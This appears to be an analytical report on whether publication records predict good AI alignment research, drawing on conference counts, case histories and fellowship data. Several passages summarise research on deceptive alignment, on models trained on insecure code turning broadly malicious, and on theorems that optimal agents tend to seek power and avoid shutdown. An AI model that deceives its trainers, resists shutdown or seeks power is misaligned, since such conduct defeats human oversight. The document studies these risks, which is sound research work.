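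One reading is that the conferences now reward work on alignment problems, with awards as well as acceptance. By one alignment researcher's informal count, about a third of ICML's best-paper awards in 2024 went to work relevant to safety. Applicants no longer have to choose between working on alignment and building a publication record, so a recent record can include direct evidence of how they choose alignment problems.

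Researchers may instead have reshaped alignment problems to suit the conferences. In several of the biggest subfields, a paper can easily report a better number, such as the share of attacks that a model resists, while success is harder to score in several of the smallest. Most of the growth also comes from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The newcomers may have been persuaded that alignment matters, or they may have noticed that papers on attacking chatbots attract more interest than papers on attacking image classifiers.

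The subfield figures don't show which reading is right. Each paper has only one label, so some research on control may appear under monitoring (53 papers) or safeguards (199). Control and deliberately misaligned models are also new topics, and much safety research comes out as reports and blog posts that nobody submits to a conference. Interpretability also fits the second reading poorly, because a paper can explain how a model does something without improving any score. Each reading is probably right about some of the 999 papers. An evaluator can often tell which applies by asking whether a paper would still be interesting if its method had failed to beat the baseline.

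### Learning from human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, NeurIPS 2017) is hard to place under either reading. It showed how to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. Companies later used the technique, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

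A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward, *R*:

probability of preferring clip 1 = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 73 percent. The system then learns to earn a high predicted reward, and its new behavior provides more clips for people to compare.

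With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, and in one game the system never learned to finish the first level. The team also needed only 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", by Christiano and colleagues, used a capabilities-style test to answer an alignment question. Its introduction says that systems may optimise a simple goal without doing what people want, and links this to concerns about misalignment. Someone skimming the paper in 2018 could easily have missed the connection, because most of the results are scores in games and robot simulations, and NeurIPS listed it under preference learning, game playing, control, reinforcement learning and robotics. The method was meant to do nearly as well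 as a system that could see the true score, using only people's choices. Testing it on tasks with a known score let the team check whether it had learned the intended goal.

Paul Christiano defends this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written soon after ChatGPT's release. He argues that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems, and that few people will take a speculative flaw in RLHF seriously if nobody has tried RLHF. More ambitious proposals use the same components, such as learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what would go wrong if it worked.

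Christiano also thinks the commercial effect was small, because other techniques worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF eventually. Christiano's rough guess is that their own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Critics in the comments found this hard to believe. One argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success did as much for AI capabilities as a $10 billion investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT owed more to its free and convenient chat interface. They came closer to agreeing when they compared ChatGPT's effect with total investment in AI. The critic put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2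 to 5 percent. They still disagreed about how much of that was due to RLHF.

The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling it economically unviable because it behaved so erratically. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, its behavior would suggest that RLHF was commercially essential. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess. Comparing OpenAI's models from before and after it adopted RLHF isn't conclusive either, because other things may also have changed.

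Another objection is that safety researchers should have left RLHF to people building products and studied the problems it wouldn't solve. This objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much money ChatGPT attracted, but it does depend on how soon companies would have developed RLHF on their own. If they would have done so two years later, Christiano and colleagues gave safety researchers two more years to study its flaws and gave companies two more years to profit from it. The sooner companies would have developed it, the smaller both effects are, so anyone who excuses the harm by arguing that RLHF was inevitable must also discount the benefit.

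*What just happened?* argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of alignment research towards boosting capabilities. The 79 percent correlation between capability and scores on MT-Bench, which tests whether a model gives answers people prefer, is consistent with that complaint. Even Christiano says that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and that researchers should be able to explain which important failure their work addresses.

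This last requirement is useful for reading a publication record. The 2017 paper could have come from excellent judgement about alignment or from an ordinary interest in training robots, and its six authors may have had different reasons for working on it. An interviewer could ask an applicant with a similar paper where the method will break down. Christiano's own answer is that RLHF stops a model from doing things that look bad, but some bad actions look fine. Someone who only wanted to raise the Atari scores would have had less reason to think about this.

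### A journal for work that doesn't fit

Some alignment researchers think the conferences serve part of the field so badly that it needs its own venue. In September 2026, *The Alignment Journal* began inviting selected authors to submit work, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its founders say existing venues move too slowly and lack suitable reviewers for some kinds of alignment research. Online forums are faster but don't certify quality, and fashion influences which posts get careful attention.

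The founders of the alignment journal want papers that need closer scrutiny than a blog post receives but don't suit a machine learning conference, for example because they don't raise a score on a popular benchmark. The journal will start with theoretical and conceptual research and judge papers on whether they are sound and deepen understanding. *An alignment journal*, a post about its planned features, describes experiments with paying reviewers and having them write abstracts. These abstracts would explain who should read a paper and what its weaknesses are, which would be more useful to an employer than knowing only that the paper was accepted.

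The founders base their belief that conferences neglect this work on what people in the field commonly report, and they acknowledge that the effect of benchmark-chasing on machine learning is contentious and poorly understood. Their own plans also show how hard it is to avoid favouring work that is easy to judge. When a commenter asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy, one of the team replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards is risky for a new technical journal, because seeming even slightly soft could damage it early on.

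### Training, reviewers and choice

If published researchers do favour capabilities-style problems, there are three possible explanations. Training may have taught them to see every problem as a score to raise. Reviewers may have rejected their other work. Or the researchers may have chosen projects they expected to pass review, regardless of what they thought was important. Each explanation would produce the same publication record, but an employer should respond to each differently.

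A habit learned in training would carry over to a new job, so a team would have to correct it or hire someone else. If reviewers are responsible, the applicant may have better alignment work among their rejected and unpublished papers, so the employer should ask for them. If the researcher was responding to incentives, the habit may disappear on a team that doesn't need to publish.

The evidence is most informative about what authors choose to write. Birhane and colleagues found that 96 percent of the highly cited papers they studied valued performance. If only half of all submitted papers had done so, those papers would have needed 24 times the others' chance of being accepted and then becoming highly cited to reach that share. Reviewers and readers are unlikely to be that selective, so most authors must already have been writing this way when they submitted. Birhane and colleagues say that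 authors write explicitly to win reviewers' approval, which also fits Yudkowsky's complaint about publishable problems, but they state this as background and did not test it. Authors would have written the same papers if they had instead learned to value performance during their training.

The growth in safety papers must also come mainly from a change in what people submit. If safety's share of submissions had stayed the same since 2019, a 25-fold rise in its share of accepted papers would require its acceptance rate to have risen 25-fold relative to other subjects. Assuming that safety papers are now accepted at the usual rate of about 27 percent, their rate in 2019 would have been only about 1 percent. Researchers' choice of subject can therefore change quickly, which makes it less likely that training fixes it permanently. The figures don't show why researchers switched, but by then language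 models had made many alignment problems possible to study, and funders were paying for the work.

Evidence about reviewers is weaker. The journal's founders believe that reviewers turn away some kinds of alignment research, but the counts include only accepted papers, so they can't show whether this happens. ICLR also publishes its rejected papers, so someone could sort all its alignment submissions into those that aim to raise a score and those that examine a failure, then compare acceptance rates. With about 340 papers of each kind, the comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 27 and 37 percent. A single year probably has enough papers, since ICLR received 19,525 submissions in 2026 and about 1,560 would be alignment papers if their share were 8 percent. The papers that examine a failure might be worse on average, so a better test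 would send reviewers the same study with one of two introductions, chosen at random.

None of these studies followed researchers through their training. A university could ask its doctoral students, in their first month and again in their final year, how they would study whether a model is honest. If more of them proposed raising a benchmark score in the final year, and similar people who had taken other jobs showed no such change over the same period, training would be the likely cause.

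## Case histories of influential alignment work

Another way to judge publication records is to look up what researchers had published before they produced influential alignment work. This approach risks cherry-picking. Someone who trusts papers can point to Dan Hendrycks, who listed nine of his own from the main conferences when adamShimi asked for examples in *What are good alignment conference papers?* (2021). A sceptic can point to Chris Olah, who helped found interpretability without a university degree.

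A fairer list needs a rule that ignores the authors' CVs. One such rule is to take works that a later review or paper by other people credits with founding a line of alignment research, or with supplying its central idea. At least five works pass:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) turned philosophical worries into a technical agenda.
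- Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on learning from human feedback, one of four "canonical" papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026).
- *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), to which the survey *AI Deception* (2025) traces the idea of mesa-optimisation.
- *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls seminal.
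- *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which started what Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) calls a new agenda.

The list depends on the selection rule. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* required more than 1,000 citations as well as expert judgement, and its other three papers are all about training language models to be helpful assistants. Three further cases below were not selected by the rule. One is Neel Nanda's work on grokking. The other two are papers by Alex Turner, which are unusually informative because he has been candid about them.

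### Three works that no main conference published

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (negative side effects), or cover its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every decision it makes (scalable oversight). It might experiment with a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (robustness to distributional shift). Philosophers had already used thought experiments to describe machines that pursue the wrong goal. Machine learning researchers could test the paper's examples on a computer, for instance by simulating a room with a vase in it and counting how often the robot breaks it.

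*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had two joint first authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Amodei had trained as a biophysicist and was listed first on a recent ICML paper on speech recognition, but its dozens of authors were in alphabetical order. Olah was known for blog posts that explained neural networks, and seems to have had no main-conference papers. Two of their co-authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had several each, and another, Paul Christiano, had published in theoretical computer science. *Concrete Problems* offered no new method or results, which would have made it an odd conference submission. A decade later, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites it as a preprint.

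*Risks from Learned Optimization* considered what happens if training produces a system that does its own optimising. Training adjusts a network until it scores well. The network can achieve this by searching through possible plans and picking the best by some internal standard, but nothing guarantees that this standard matches the score. If the system also understands that it is being trained, it might behave well only to avoid being changed. This possibility, called deceptive alignment, motivated the experiments with planted security holes described earlier.

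"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) contained no experiments and was published as a series of forum posts and a preprint. Its first author, Evan Hubinger, had recently been an undergraduate and an intern at MIRI. Neither he nor his four co-authors seem to have had a paper in the main track of a machine learning conference. Hubinger later led the Anthropic team that ran the best-known experiment on behaviour deliberately planted in a model, so he helped raise the paper's question years before there was evidence that he could carry out experiments well.

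An influential idea can still be wrong. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) attacks a common argument for expecting deceptive alignment, that far more possible systems would scheme than would not. Turner points out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will always memorise their training data and never generalise, because far more functions memorise than generalise. Hubinger replied that the argument should count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them. A team that hired Hubinger because *Risks from Learned Optimization* seemed to show good problem choice would have been right by Hubinger's account and badly wrong by Turner's.

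*Toy Models of Superposition* asked why single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things. It concluded that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which causes little error because most features are absent most of the time. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) describes the test bed as a one-layer network that compresses and then reconstructs its input.

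A smaller example shows why sharing space works. Suppose a network has one number in which to store two features, such as "this text is in French" and "this text mentions a bridge". Each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, and when present has a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can store the first strength minus the second, then read a positive number as French and a negative one as a bridge. It makes mistakes only when both are present. Alternatively, it can store French alone and always report that there is no bridge. The average squared errors are

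sharing: *p*²/3  dropping one feature: *p*/3

At *p* = 0.05, sharing has a twentieth of the error. This matters for alignment because someone looking for a "deception" neuron may find one that also responds to French, so they need to separate the features first. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* says that exploring this hypothesis led to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating them.

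*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) appeared without conference review on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for Anthropic's interpretability research. Its first author, Nelson Elhage, had been a software engineer and seems to have had no main-conference papers. The paper's entry in the reference list of *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) names 16 authors, including Roger Grosse and Martin Wattenberg, who both had long publication records.

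Its legacy is also disputed. Arb Research lists 44 outputs from 2025 on this kind of feature-finding, but the critiques it lists include a Google DeepMind team's report of negative results and decision to give the tool lower priority.

None of these three histories shows that a conference rejected important work. A missing acceptance may only mean that nobody submitted.

### Two that passed review

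Grokking is a sudden improvement long after a network seems to have finished learning. A small network trained on addition modulo 113 first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. Thousands of training steps later, it starts getting the others right too. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such a network to see what had changed.

They found that it had learned to place numbers on circles. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their angles, then scores every possible answer *c* by adding up terms of the form

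cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for a few values of *k*. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. One term alone would hardly do, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998, but different values of *k* favour different wrong answers, so the sum makes the right one stand out. The network had been building this method gradually while its accuracy on new examples barely moved. The jump came only as it discarded what it had memorised. If dangerous abilities develop in the same way, measurements inside a model might give warning before its behaviour does.

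Before "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability", Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic and co-authored research on its website, but he seems to have had no paper at the three main conferences. He and Tom Lieberum posted the main results online in August 2022. ICLR accepted the conference version for 2023, with Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, as last author. An employer counting papers in the summer of 2022 would have missed the best evidence about Nanda, which was about to become public.

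*Emergent Misalignment* is the strongest of these cases for treating publication records as evidence of ability. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also credits them with the crucial control. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, which showed that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

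The finding had practical importance because developers routinely train models on narrow tasks. Others have since produced the same effect by training models that cheat to earn reward. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that after some common remedies, general tests no longer detect the misalignment, but it persists on prompts that resemble the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still typically score a model on Betley's eight original questions or an extended set of 56. Across 104 combinations of model and training data, scores on the eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the overall change in behaviour but left about 40 percent of the variation in the kinds of misbehaviour unexplained.

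Betley already had at least three main-conference papers, all from about the previous year and all with Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI. The papers were about what language models know about themselves and can infer from their training data. The new finding grew out of that work, when the team questioned a model it had trained on insecure code for another purpose. ICML accepted the resulting paper in 2025.

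Luck played a part, since nobody had set out to find the effect. But someone had to think of asking the model about unrelated subjects, and then of the security-course control. Betley's three earlier papers used similar methods on neighbouring questions, so reading them would have given good evidence of both abilities, and much more than counting them would have.

### Turner's power-seeking theorems

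*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave the first formal theory of instrumental convergence, the old conjecture that agents with different goals would pursue the same subgoals. It treated power as the shared subgoal. The paper was a NeurIPS spotlight, and Turner, then a doctoral student, already had one from 2020.

The theory defines the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

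POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V**(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in situation *s*, *V** is the highest total reward the agent can collect from there, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the agent can move to any of *n* final states and stay there forever, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the state with the highest reward, so its power is the average value of the largest of *n* random numbers, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). Its power is 0.5 with one option and 0.75 with three.

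Suppose the agent can eat candy and stop, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If it cares enough about the future, only the final state matters. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be best, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of possible goals. If the candy option is replaced with being switched off, and waiting leads to more alternatives, shutdown is optimal for hardly any goals. The published theorems extend this reasoning to environments with suitable symmetries.

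Turner later came to doubt how much this mattered. In a 2022 retrospective on his doctorate, he wrote that he had stayed with comfortable, well-defined problems because proving theorems felt good, and that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier. He was still proud of the paper and of turning a mystery into something provable. In March 2024 he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on the theorems. In October 2024 he said he was conflicted, because he found the mathematics elegant but sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop "(potentially) misleading people into thinking optimal policies are practically relevant" to predicting whether trained systems will seek power.

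Turner has two objections to the theorems. First, they describe agents that always make the best possible choice, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), a sequel that NeurIPS also accepted, removed this assumption. Second, the theorems treat the reward as the agent's goal. In training, reward only determines how strongly each example changes the network, which may end up with a different goal or no particular goal. Turner thinks the sequel makes this mistake too, though less badly.

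The original paper warned in its conclusion that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results did not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. Reviewers could accept the theorems as correct and new without deciding whether they applied to real systems. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raised that question in an online discussion of the theory and said that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner argued back, but later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had made the work far less impactful.

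Turner's own doubts seem to have been growing before the conference. In September 2021 he told the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about producing the properties people want from advanced AI.

Turner's later verdict isn't the only reasonable one. A DeepMind researcher commented on the 2022 retrospective that a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference than older essays for explaining the idea to machine learning colleagues. This benefit came partly from the venue, though, and Turner fears that the same readers learned the wrong lesson.

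Turner's retrospective also supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint about publishable problems. He wrote that he had felt insecure about his credentials and set out to become respected first, and that this goal shaped his work more than he realised. Many researchers might say the same, but this account is one person's memory, and Turner had a new theory to promote when he wrote it.

### Steering vectors

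After the theorems, Turner moved to experiments. In 2023 he and his collaborators found that they could change what a language model writes by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. They made one by running the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. Adding this vector while the model wrote about something else made the text more loving. Related methods already existed, but Turner helped make this one popular, and by his account dozens of follow-up papers appeared within two years.

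MATS, the fellowship programme where Alex Turner mentors, calls steering a "now-staple" technique in its profile *Alex Turner*. MATS helped to produce the work, so this doesn't count as outside praise. Turner's publication list, *Alexander Matt Turner*, gives the original steering paper as a preprint and a follow-up as an ACL paper.

Turner reports that in January 2023, when the method had worked only on a few mazes, he wrote down a 60 percent chance that it would be a big deal for language models. This written forecast makes the case useful, because it is better evidence of his research taste than anything in his publication record. It is still a single success, and he later helped to find that steering did not improve one of Google's models on benchmarks.

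By his own standards, Turner was choosing problems poorly when he wrote his three NeurIPS papers and better when he wrote a preprint. Hendrycks, who had a longer record, had chosen differently. In the 2021 thread he told adamShimi that work in small grid worlds and simulated robots was less likely to last than work on images and text. Turner's 2020 spotlight was about avoiding side effects in a grid-based game, and he wrote in 2024 that this line of work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. Both researchers had NeurIPS papers, and a funder could not have told from their records alone which one to back.

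### What the cases add up to

| Work | Lead author's earlier main-conference papers | Co-author with such papers? | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Amodei: one; Olah: none known | Yes | Preprint |
| Learning from human feedback (2017) | Christiano: none known | Yes | NeurIPS |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) | Hubinger: none known | None known | Forum and preprint |
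| Turner and colleagues (2021) | Turner: one | Yes | NeurIPS |
| *Toy Models* (2022) | Elhage: none known | Yes | Anthropic's website |
| Grokking (2023) | Nanda: none known | Yes | ICLR |
| Steering vectors (2023) | Turner: three | Not checked | Preprint |
| *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) | Betley: at least three | Yes | ICML |

"None known" means that no main-conference paper was easy to find, so a minor co-authorship could be missing. If Amodei counts as the lead author of *Concrete Problems*, four of the eight works came from someone with a record and four from someone without one. In each group, two appeared at a main conference and two elsewhere. These counts do not show that records make no difference.

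The table can't support that conclusion, or the opposite one, because it leaves out everyone who had the same kind of record and produced nothing notable. Among the five works that pass the rule, two lead authors had a record and three did not. If *R* people with records and *N* people without them tried to do important alignment research, then

success rate with a record / success rate without = (2/*R*) / (3/*N*) = 2*N* / 3*R*

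If 100 people with publication records and 3,000 without tried alignment research, those with records succeeded at 20 times the rate of those without. If 2,000 with records and only 200 without tried, those without records were 15 times as likely to succeed. The two rates are equal if 40 percent of those who tried had a record. Nobody knows the real share, and it has surely changed since 2016.

The figure of two out of five is itself very uncertain. Even if the five works were a random sample of founding works, the true share by people with publication records could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. And they aren't a random sample, because reviews tend to include work that other people could easily build on. Arb Research admits to capturing mostly "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write a paper about.

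Timing makes the early cases harder to interpret. The main conferences accepted hardly any safety papers in 2019, so Hubinger had little chance to build a publication record in the subject by then. A newcomer in 2026 has had far more opportunity, so an empty record may now mean something different.

Prestige can also affect which work becomes influential. Amodei and Olah wrote *Concrete Problems* while at Google, and Elhage worked at Anthropic. An equally good idea from an unknown student may have been ignored, and would then be missing from every list of founding works. To correct for this, someone would have to find the neglected work and judge it on its merits, in addition to knowing how many people tried.

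A better study would include all alignment work, whether or not it became influential. Arb Research says it processed every arXiv paper on alignment and every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment discussion, for its 2025 review. Someone could record each first author's earlier papers now and check in five years which works had started a line of research. The study would have to be large because such successes are rare. If 2 percent of works by first authors with publication records succeeded and 1 percent of works by other first authors did, it would need about 2,300 works in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Having experts rate a random sample of a few hundred works would take less work, but it would measure ordinary quality and could miss the rare work that changes the field.

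### Teams that combined a record with a question

Most of these works came from teams whose members had different backgrounds. Nanda brought the grokking results, and Steinhardt had long experience in turning results into papers. Turner brought the conjecture about power to a team that included his supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli, an established machine learning researcher. Turner had looked for a supervisor who would let him work on AI safety, even at some risk to his funding. On *Toy Models*, former engineers worked with professors.

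*Risks from Learned Optimization* shows that an alignment team can produce influential work without a member who has a machine learning publication record. The other cases are weaker evidence that teams need such a member than they seem, because large teams usually include one anyway. If a fifth of researchers had main-conference papers and teams formed at random, a team of five would include at least one of them 67 percent of the time, and a team of 16 would 97 percent of the time.

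Mixed teams also make publication records harder to interpret. After 2023, Nanda and Steinhardt could both list the grokking paper, but their CVs alone wouldn't show who came up with the question. The forum post from August 2022 helps to settle this. Few projects have such clear evidence, so an evaluator could ask applicants for the earliest document in which they proposed the idea, even if it is only an email.

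How much a newcomer adds also depends on what the team lacks. A group of fast experimenters with no clear idea what to test could have gained a lot from someone like Hubinger in 2019, but his publication record would have given them no reason to interview him. Colleagues also affect how well a researcher can work. Hendrycks said he avoided reinforcement learning partly because he lacked colleagues in that field, and he thought people needed to belong to a larger group to do it well. The same applicant might therefore accomplish far more in one team than in another.

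## What fellowships, employers and funders have observed

Case histories leave out people who never produced anything notable. Employers, fellowships and funders saw those people at work, so they have evidence that nobody else has, but most have shared it only as impressions.

### Which researchers a record can identify

MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with alignment mentors, has twice asked employers and funders whom they want. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others, and described three types of researcher. Connectors open new lines of research by linking experiments to theory. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for managing people and projects.

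A publication record should be better at identifying Iterators than Connectors or Amplifiers. According to yams and colleagues, if two postdocs have spent equally long in academia, the one with substantially more papers of similar quality is the better Iterator. Connectors are "extremely difficult" to identify in advance, and the most widely supported method was a series of conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Management experience is a strong sign of an Amplifier, but a list of papers doesn't show it.

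This fits the hypothesis that papers are evidence of execution skill and little else, but the people named as examples fit it less well. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, both Connectors, had no known papers at the main machine learning conferences before their best-known alignment work, although Christiano had published in theoretical computer science. Neel Nanda, whom the interviewers class as an Iterator, had none before his work on grokking. Turner, another Connector, had three before his work on steering vectors. Comparing paper counts may work for postdocs but miss people who learned to run experiments outside academia.

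In 2024, most organisations wanted Iterators and few wanted Connectors. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's idea and then need Iterators to test it. One commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An employer that hires mostly Iterators may find publication records useful without ever learning whether they help identify other kinds of researchers.

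### What employers learn by working with someone

MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They put most weight on having worked with a candidate or a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. MATS concludes that this is far richer evidence than "credentials, interviews, or even publications". This is because supervisors are scarce and each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors. Organisations therefore look for people who need little help, and a finished paper doesn't show how much help its author had.

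Iterators are still in demand, but most of the technical organisations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily experimental work. If they are right, employers will be looking for the type of researcher who is hardest to identify from papers. In the illustrative model, a publication record is a much weaker predictor of performance when a job depends mainly on choosing problems.

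MATS calls its findings a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study, and has not systematically checked how accurate the 2024 interviews proved to be. The 23 interviewees work in a small field and often hire from the same fellowships, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 23 independent observations would be.

A manager's experience is good evidence about the people they hired, but much weaker evidence about which hiring method works. A manager who hired ten people after working with them and ten based on their CVs could reliably detect a difference between the groups only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have done, and selection weakens any correlation between a hiring criterion and performance among the hires. Someone who vouched for a former collaborator also has a reason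 to think well of their work.

### What MATS found in its own data

MATS (May 2026) compared several cohorts' applications with the fellows' later performance, which it measured by averaging mentors' ratings out of 10 for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to checking whether applicants' papers predict how well they do alignment work.

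MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used a coding test, education and counts of relevant experience. For the two later cohorts it added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together these features explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variance in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. (MATS describes this as less than 25 percent, although two of the figures are higher.) Part of that is noise, because a model with many features and few people will fit some of the luck in the data. The usual correction is

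adjusted *R*² = 1 − (1 − *R*²)(*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

where *R*² is the share of variance explained, *n* is the number of fellows and *k* is the number of features. With five features in the first cohort, nine in the others and 55 to 67 fellows in each, the corrected figures are about 0, 23 and 12 percent.

The publication record was only one of those features, but another analysis sets an upper limit on its contribution. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that the reviewers' four scores alone explained 16 percent of the variance in mentors' ratings among 86 fellows in one cohort and 18 percent among 59 in the next. One score can't explain more than all four together, so the publication score's correlation with the ratings was at most √0.161 = 0.40 in the first cohort and √0.183 = 0.43 in the second. After correction, the four scores explain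 about 12 percent in both. If each contributed an equal and separate share, the publication score would correlate with the ratings at √0.03 = 0.17.

These correlations are among people MATS had already selected, so a publication record may well predict more among applicants in general. MATS recommends that reviewers keep scoring publication records, which it calls the most consistent signal across cohorts. That recommendation seems to rest mainly on how well the score predicts later papers, since the analysis found no feature that strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts.

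Programming tests did worse. In 2024, yams and colleagues suggested that between two applicants with the same score on CodeSignal, a timed coding test, the faster one was the stronger Iterator. MATS later found that CodeSignal scores predicted who got into three cohorts but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of those admitted. The rule about counting papers came from the same interviews and should be checked in a similar way.

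Fellows' referees are a rough guide to which of them have a conventional machine learning background. In one cohort of 86 fellows, MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the 40 with a referee from academic machine learning had an average rating of 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest. The 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, against 7.31. The first gap is roughly twice its standard error, but MATS compared seven kinds of referee, so it could easily be due to chance. Half of each rating also concerned AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, where a newcomer would probably be weaker at first, however good their experiments were.

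MATS also has to decide how much credit to give for research outside alignment. In 2026 a language model scored each applicant's materials, and MATS multiplied the score for research skills by 1 if the experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. The applicant with four image-model papers would probably have lost between 15 and 40 percent of that score. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* found that other discounts were hardly any better at predicting which applicants mentors would put on their lists of people to accept. The discounts therefore match mentors' preferences, but those preferences may not match who does good research.

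### When papers are also the measure of success

An applicant's publication record predicts later publications more clearly than it predicts mentors' ratings. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the publication score was the strongest predictor in both cohorts that had such a score. When comparing a fellow who later published with one who didn't, the models gave the higher score to the one who published 72 to 78 percent of the time. MATS tested the models on the same small groups it had used to build them, so the models would do worse on new applicants.

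MATS calls the result unsurprising, because the predictor and the outcome both measure publishing. Knowing what reviewers like or having a famous co-author helps a person publish both before and after a fellowship. In the illustrative model, if people's traits and the weights stay the same and only luck changes, the correlation between their earlier and later records is 0.56, of which problem choice contributes only 0.04. A programme that checked records against later papers might conclude that records are a good way to find alignment researchers. If it mainly wanted people who choose good problems, the relevant correlation would be the one between records and problem choice, which is 0.2.

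The same person can also do well on one measure of success and poorly on another. MATS fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the grades had almost no correlation with whether a fellow later published (between −0.03 and 0.08). The grades' correlation with mentors' ratings was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The grades may be mostly noise, or they may reflect problem choice, which publication and mentors' ratings largely miss.

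Programmes still cite papers as the main evidence of their results. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations and a combined h-index of 37. MATS also reported that in an earlier survey, 68 percent of the 72 alumni who replied had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. The response rate was 46 percent, so if none of the other alumni had published, the share among all alumni would be 31 percent.

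A fellowship can also improve a researcher's record more than their ability. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill and 30 mentioned a stronger CV.

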